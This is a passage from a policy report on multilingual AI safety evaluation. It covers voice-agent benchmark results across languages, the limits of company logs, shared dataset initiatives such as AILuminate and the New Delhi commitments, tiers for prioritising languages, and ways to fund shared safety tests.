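Two recent benchmarks for voice agents mainly measure whether customers get what they called for, so their results shouldn't count as evidence of safety. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva et al., 2026) simulated 4,500 calls in six languages. Compared with English, task completion changed by no more than 3.2 percentage points in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi, but fell by 14.7 points in Korean and 8.4 in Mandarin.

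Many of the Korean and Mandarin calls failed at the identity check. Agents found the right customer record in 81% to 85% of English calls, 60% to 74% of Mandarin calls and 26% to 56% of Korean calls. Korean and Chinese callers give their family name first, and the agents often entered it as a given name. Customers who call back may well have the same problem, since Caciolai and colleagues found in tests on other tasks that most agents kept failing the same non-English tasks on repeated attempts.

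A safety test for fixes to the identity failures is also still missing. A company could help Korean customers by accepting approximate name matches, but an impostor with a similar name might then get into a customer's account. Testers would have to include both honest callers and impostors to see whether the fix had made accounts less secure.

Text tests can't replace phone tests. Two text systems completed 82% of the Korean tasks, while the voice systems averaged 40.9%. The models also differed, so speech may not explain the whole gap. Native reviewers also noticed that some voice agents omitted Korean honorifics or spoke the internal names of software tools aloud. Customers might find these errors rude or baffling, but they are much less serious than leaking an address.

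The newest results come from Bogavelli's *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (2026), which the business software company ServiceNow published on 2 December. The benchmark tests six voice systems in nine languages on 213 business scenarios. Of these, 83 concern human resources services, according to ServiceNow's *EVA-Bench Data 2.0*. The figures below come from Le Fil IA's *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026), an AI-written summary.

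Accuracy averaged 17 points lower than in English, and scores for the experience of the conversation averaged 11 points lower. Accuracy fell by 35 points in Japanese, 26 in Korean and only 6 in German. The ranking of the systems also changed. Cartesia's system scored 0.86 in English but 0.32 in Japanese, where Google's Gemini 3.8 Live scored 0.50. A Japanese company that chose a system by its English score could therefore pick one that performs worse in Japanese.

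Cartesia succeeded in 86% of the scenarios in English, but in only 7% of them did it succeed in all nine languages, and no system exceeded 12% on that measure. Requiring success in every language makes these results look worse than they are, as with IndicSafe's 12.8%. The separate results for each language are much more useful to a company that operates in Japan.

### What company logs leave out

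Hiring screens and customer service both still lack the data needed to answer the main safety questions. Hiring tests need matched applications with local signs of caste, tribe or region, written in the languages applicants use, and recruiters who can confirm that each pair is equally qualified. The tests also need recordings of the same interview answer in different accents. Customer service tests need calls written by native speakers that include impostors, indirect refusals, changes of language and local payment systems, along with a record of what the agent should do to the account. *MAPS* offers 805 agent tasks, some of them about security, in eleven languages besides English, but it translated them from existing benchmarks.

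Companies that already use these systems have millions of real applications and calls that could be used for testing, but their logs don't show what the system should have done in each case. An employer never learns how well an applicant rejected by its screen would have done the job, and a call centre may mark a case "resolved" because the customer gave up.

Logs also contain almost no natural pairs, since two real applicants rarely have the same qualifications. Few employers record caste or tribe, and privacy law often restricts them from doing so. Employers also have a reason not to check, because an analysis showing that their screen rejects Scheduled Caste applicants more often could become evidence against them in court. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk hiring systems may eventually force more companies to check, but they don't require anyone to publish a multilingual dataset.

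The customers a service fails worst are often missing from its logs. Suppose 1,000 customers call in Korean and the agent can't find the accounts of 500. If the company reviews only calls that reached an account, it will miss the most common failure. Other customers switch to English because they expect trouble, so the logs understate the demand for Korean. Calls involving undetected fraud will probably look the same in the logs as calls from satisfied customers.

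Even a complete log is hard to reuse, because the customer's recorded replies may not fit a new agent's questions. A company also has to remove names and account numbers before it shares a transcript, but those details caused many of the Korean failures. The company can replace them with invented ones, as long as someone who knows Korean preserves the order and spelling that caused the failures.

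Logs are still the best record of how customers talk, and companies could share what they learn from the logs without releasing transcripts. A bank could publish a short description of each common failure, such as an agent that looked up a family name as a given name. Native speakers could then write new calls that reproduce the failure, some with an honest customer and others with an impostor.

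## Who is building shared datasets

Few companies publish what they learn from their logs, so most safety tests that outsiders can use come from joint projects. The table compares the main projects as of early December 2026.

| Effort | Promise | Released so far | Who pays | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Chinese and Hindi tests in 2025, then a text-and-image test for Asia in summer 2026 | English and French tests, and a limited Chinese one | MLCommons' members and partners | Practice prompts are public, official ones are secret |
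| New Delhi commitments | Company tests in more languages, and help for local testers | A question on a voluntary reporting form | Each company | Each company decides |
| Government joint tests | Better methods for testing across languages | Reports on ten languages, then nine | Taxpayers | Anyone can read the reports |
| Gates Foundation coalition | AI tools for 3.4 billion people in their own languages within five years | A joint statement | Charities, companies and governments | Anyone, under open licences |

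### AILuminate after French

In February 2025, MLCommons (2025) released a French version of AILuminate, about as large as the English one, and promised Chinese and Hindi versions later that year. In May, MLCommons (2025) published trial scores in Chinese and said it would develop a Hindi test with NASSCOM, India's technology trade association. In 2026, MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* still listed text tests only in English, French and, to a limited extent, Chinese.

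The lack of a Hindi test is surprising because MLCommons already had 2,000 Hindi prompts from Tattle, which it describes as part of a Hindi benchmark. But a working test also needs judges that can grade Hindi answers. MLCommons says weak models and judges are a known obstacle in many African languages, and the same problem may have delayed the Hindi test. If so, paying for more prompts would not have produced a test any sooner.

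MLCommons has since turned to prompts that pair a question with a picture, which it described in March 2026. A user might photograph a bottle of coloured liquid with herbs in it and ask whether it is safe to drink. The right answer depends on whether the bottle contains a local drink, a concentrated syrup or cleaning fluid. Other prompts ask about customs, such as whether a clock is a good retirement present for a Chinese colleague. It isn't, because in Chinese "giving a clock" sounds like a phrase about funerals. Partners in each country decide what counts as a good answer there.

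By then the project had more than 7,000 prompts from four places and aimed to cover at least six regions of East and South Asia and 11 dialects. Most of the prompts seem to have been written in English first, since MLCommons reports that each English prompt has a translation into at least one local language, such as Hindi or Tamil. The subjects are local, but the wording may differ from what a Tamil speaker would type. MLCommons also plans to include prompts originally written in local dialects.

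MLCommons planned to publish part of the dataset in June 2026 and a first version of the benchmark that summer. In July the Frontier Model Forum described Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese as planned additions to AILuminate, and MLCommons doesn't appear to have released the dataset since. Even after its release, Hindi speakers may lack the test promised for 2025, because MLCommons' examples are mostly about advice on customs and unfamiliar objects, which wouldn't show whether a chatbot helps with fraud.

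One of the project's three leaders works for Microsoft and the other two work for Google DeepMind. Both companies sell models that could be graded with the test. Developers have the staff and money for this work, and the partners include universities and government bodies in India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The results would still be more credible if someone outside the companies chose and held the secret prompts.

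### The New Delhi commitments

At a global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, leading developers made two voluntary promises called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The first was to publish anonymised data on how people use AI. The second was to "evaluate multilingual capabilities on a subset of languages and cultural contexts" and to work with local organisations on tests for under-represented ones. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, quotes parts of the second promise in its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*.

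This wording leaves companies a lot of freedom. "Capabilities" needn't include safety, so a company could test whether its model solves maths problems in Tamil and never check whether it helps with fraud. A company could also test only two languages, since two would be enough for a "subset".

*India's AI Trajectory* (2026), a summary by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists 11 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. No Chinese developer is on the list, although Alibaba and DeepSeek make some of the most widely used open models. According to the summary, the companies agreed to publish their usage data by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027, but the summary gives no deadline for the language tests. India's technology minister also didn't mention a deadline for the tests, or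 any way to measure success, in the speech transcribed in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026).

The clearest follow-up so far is a new version of the OECD's voluntary questionnaire for AI companies, launched in May 2026, which has a box to tick for multilingual and cross-cultural testing and a space for details. According to OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations had promised to fill it in, including Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta were not on the list, though they can still send a report at any time. The OECD publishes the reports, so outsiders will be able to compare what companies write, but the tick box alone doesn't show how many languages a company tested.

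Individual companies have also started projects with local groups. The Asia Group reports that Anthropic is working on locally relevant tests with three Indian organisations, Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. It isn't clear how much of this work Anthropic would have done without the commitments.

Observers disagree about how much the promises are worth. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, that any commitments at all were a good sign and might lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, objected that the official outcome left out many of the dangers discussed at the summit, such as those to children. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the promise but fear it could become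 a box-ticking exercise. They want tests independent of the companies, detailed results published regularly, and money for local researchers.

Publishing results would be the easiest of these to add. Each company that signed could list the languages it had tested, the number of prompts in each, and the rates of unsafe answers and over-refusal, without revealing any of the prompts. A reader in Dhaka could then see whether Bengali had been tested.

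### Who does which part

Government institutes have done most of the joint testing. In their exercises, each institute prepared and checked particular languages, not necessarily those of its own country. Canada's institute handled Cantonese and Farsi, for example, because institutes can often find native speakers among immigrants. This is a practical way to cover languages whose home countries have no institute, though immigrants may not know the latest frauds in those countries. Kenya's institute was the only African one in the exercises, and Swahili was the only African language.

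Community groups have contacts that governments and companies often lack. The best known in Africa is Masakhane, a grassroots organisation of African researchers who work on technology for African languages. MLCommons asked it to assess which of these languages were ready for a future version of AILuminate, using criteria much like those in the readiness report by Azime and colleagues. Such an assessment can help decide where to start, but people still have to write the prompts. Masakhane can probably find them if someone funds the work.

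Universities build many of the datasets, often with money from several sources. *CultureConverse* (2026), which simulates conversations about East and South-East Asian cultures, had support from public bodies in Singapore, South Korea and Japan and from Microsoft Research Asia. Researchers in Central Asia would struggle to find a similar range of funders.

Singapore has gone further than most governments. According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), it has a S$70 million programme to develop models suited to South-East Asia. The programme builds on SEA-LION, a family of models that supports 13 of the region's languages. Singapore also ran the red-teaming challenge described earlier, but the S$70 million is for developing models, which does not necessarily produce safety tests in languages such as Thai or Vietnamese.

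Developers publish tests of knowledge more readily than tests of safety. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a benchmark of Indian culture in 12 languages, and Cohere's *Global MMLU* tests general knowledge in 42. Knowledge questions are harmless to publish and advertise a model that does well on them, whereas a safety test may embarrass its developer and its prompts can help attackers. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to keep safety prompts private, but it doesn't justify withholding the results.

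The newest and largest effort is the coalition described in the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, which about 60 organisations and individuals joined in September 2026. Members include Masakhane, AI Singapore, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation and the World Bank. They plan to share language data openly and build benchmarks that track progress. The statement mentions reaching people safely, but describes safety in terms of privacy, consent and control over data. It contains no plan to test whether models refuse harmful requests or respond well to a suicidal user.

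If the coalition succeeds, billions of people will start using AI in languages with few or no safety tests. More text should help developers make their models safer in those languages, but somebody would still have to check that it had. The coalition could add safety prompts to its benchmarks fairly cheaply, since it will already be working with native speakers.

### Which languages come first

The Frontier Model Forum suggests dividing languages into three tiers. Languages in the first tier would get full tests of dangerous capabilities, and those in the second would get basic ones. The third tier would get some research money and a "minimum safety floor", which the Forum doesn't define. A language's tier would depend on how many people speak it, whether dangerous groups use it, how much text and expertise exist, and whether it adds a new language family or script. The Forum doesn't assign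 any languages to tiers, but its criteria suggest roughly the following.

| Language | Reasons for a higher tier | Reasons for a lower tier | Likely tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | Most native speakers of any language, plenty of text, state-linked hackers | None | First |
| Korean | Its own script, plenty of text, North Korean hackers | Fewer speakers than Bengali | First |
| Bengali | 232 million native speakers, its own script | Little text online | First or second |
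| Tamil | A Dravidian language with its own script | Fewer speakers than Hindi | Second |
| Hausa | Tens of millions of speakers | Very little text, hardly any tests | Second or third |
| Nyanja | Rated ready for a benchmark by Azime and colleagues | Fewer speakers, very little text | Third |

A language's tier can depend on how the criteria are weighted. Bengali belongs in the first tier if the number of speakers matters most, but in the second if existing text and expertise do. The Forum lists a shortage of resources in a language as a reason to consider testing it, since attackers may exploit weak safeguards, but it also lists the availability of resources as a reason to put a language in the top tier.

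Choosing languages that already have resources would mostly hurt people in poorer countries. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* points out that these people's languages are under-represented online. This choice would also prolong the shortage, because testing a language produces experts and data, and without them the language would stay in a low tier. Dialect speakers could lose out even in the top tier, for example if the Arabic test covered only formal Arabic.

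The Forum designed its tiers for biological weapons, hacking and similar dangers, where they make more sense. A weapon built with instructions in Korean could kill people who don't speak Korean, so it is reasonable to test first in the languages that likely attackers use. With self-harm or bad medical advice, the person in danger is usually the user, so the harm depends on how many people ask and how often the model answers badly.

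Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 messages about self-harm in Korean and answers 1% of them dangerously. It also receives 20,000 in Hausa and answers 15% of those dangerously. That makes 1,000 dangerous answers in Korean and 3,000 in Hausa. A company that ranked languages by number of messages would test Korean first and miss the larger problem in Hausa.

A small first test in every language would help avoid this mistake. As with the emergencies in Telugu, a model that handled 59 independent prompts about one harm without a failure would be unlikely to have a failure rate above about 5%. Under the earlier assumptions, writing and reviewing 59 prompts takes about 25 hours and costs roughly $470 to $1,330. For all 1,500 or so languages with easily accessible data, the total would be $700,000 to $2 million. Finding the writers would probably cost more than paying them, and someone would have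 to grade the answers. But any language in which the model failed could move up a tier, even if it has little text.

### Paying for a test that everyone can use

A shared dataset has some features of a public good. People can benefit from it whether or not they helped pay for it, so everyone usually waits for someone else to build it. Publishing a safety dataset also shortens its useful life, because published prompts leak into training data.

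The larger budget worked out earlier, with 680 prompts for each of 12 harms in ten languages, came to as much as $1.8 million. Suppose such a dataset would be worth $300,000 to each of the 11 New Delhi signatories because it would help them avoid scandals and lawsuits. It would be worth $3.3 million to them together, so it would be worth building, but none of them would pay for it alone. If they split the cost equally, each would pay about $164,000 and gain a net $136,000, but a company that let the other ten pay would gain the full $300,000.

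Large developers have reasons besides cost not to build shared datasets. A test in Hausa might attract hardly any new customers, and a bad result would be public. A company may also prefer a private dataset, which lets it improve its own model without helping its competitors.

Governments have similar reasons to wait. If Kenya paid for a good Swahili test, Tanzania and foreign AI companies would benefit too. A ministry can also get more attention for a national language model than for a list of prompts that models fail on. And some governments would rather not pay for prompts about their own treatment of minorities or activists, which is one reason not to leave the work entirely to them.

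University researchers build datasets because a new one leads to a publication. Updating an old one usually doesn't, so many datasets go out of date when the grant ends and the student who ran the project leaves.

Conditional pledges would solve part of the free-rider problem. Each company would promise to pay its share only if, say, eight of the others did the same, so none would risk paying alone. Shares could depend on revenue, since Soket shouldn't have to pay as much as Google. The fund would need independent managers, or the companies could steer it away from languages in which their models do badly.

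Charities could pay for datasets in the languages that no company wants to fund. The Gates Foundation has committed $1 billion to AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to help build and deliver equitable AI* (2026), published in September. One per cent of that, $10 million, would cover writing and reviewing 680 prompts per harm in roughly 55 to 150 languages. Grants tend to end after a few years, so they suit the first version of a dataset better than its upkeep.

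A shared dataset could charge fees to pay native speakers to write replacement prompts. It could copy AILuminate's split between practice and official prompts, charging large developers for each official grade and giving universities and small local companies the practice prompts for free. But a developer can decline to take the test, especially in a language where it expects a poor grade.

The Forum expects a growing need for shared tests on weapons and serious hacking, with access restricted from the start. A government institute could run such a test on a company's model and return only the scores. Smaller countries could take part by sending a few vetted experts, without building their own secure facility.

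Public buyers could give developers a stronger reason to take part. A Nigerian health ministry buying a chatbot for pregnant women could require recent results in Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo from a test that the seller didn't control. It would have to allow time for somebody to build that test, or no company could bid. If several ministries set the same condition, developers would have a reason to share the cost, and none of the ministries would need to wait for a new law or another summit.
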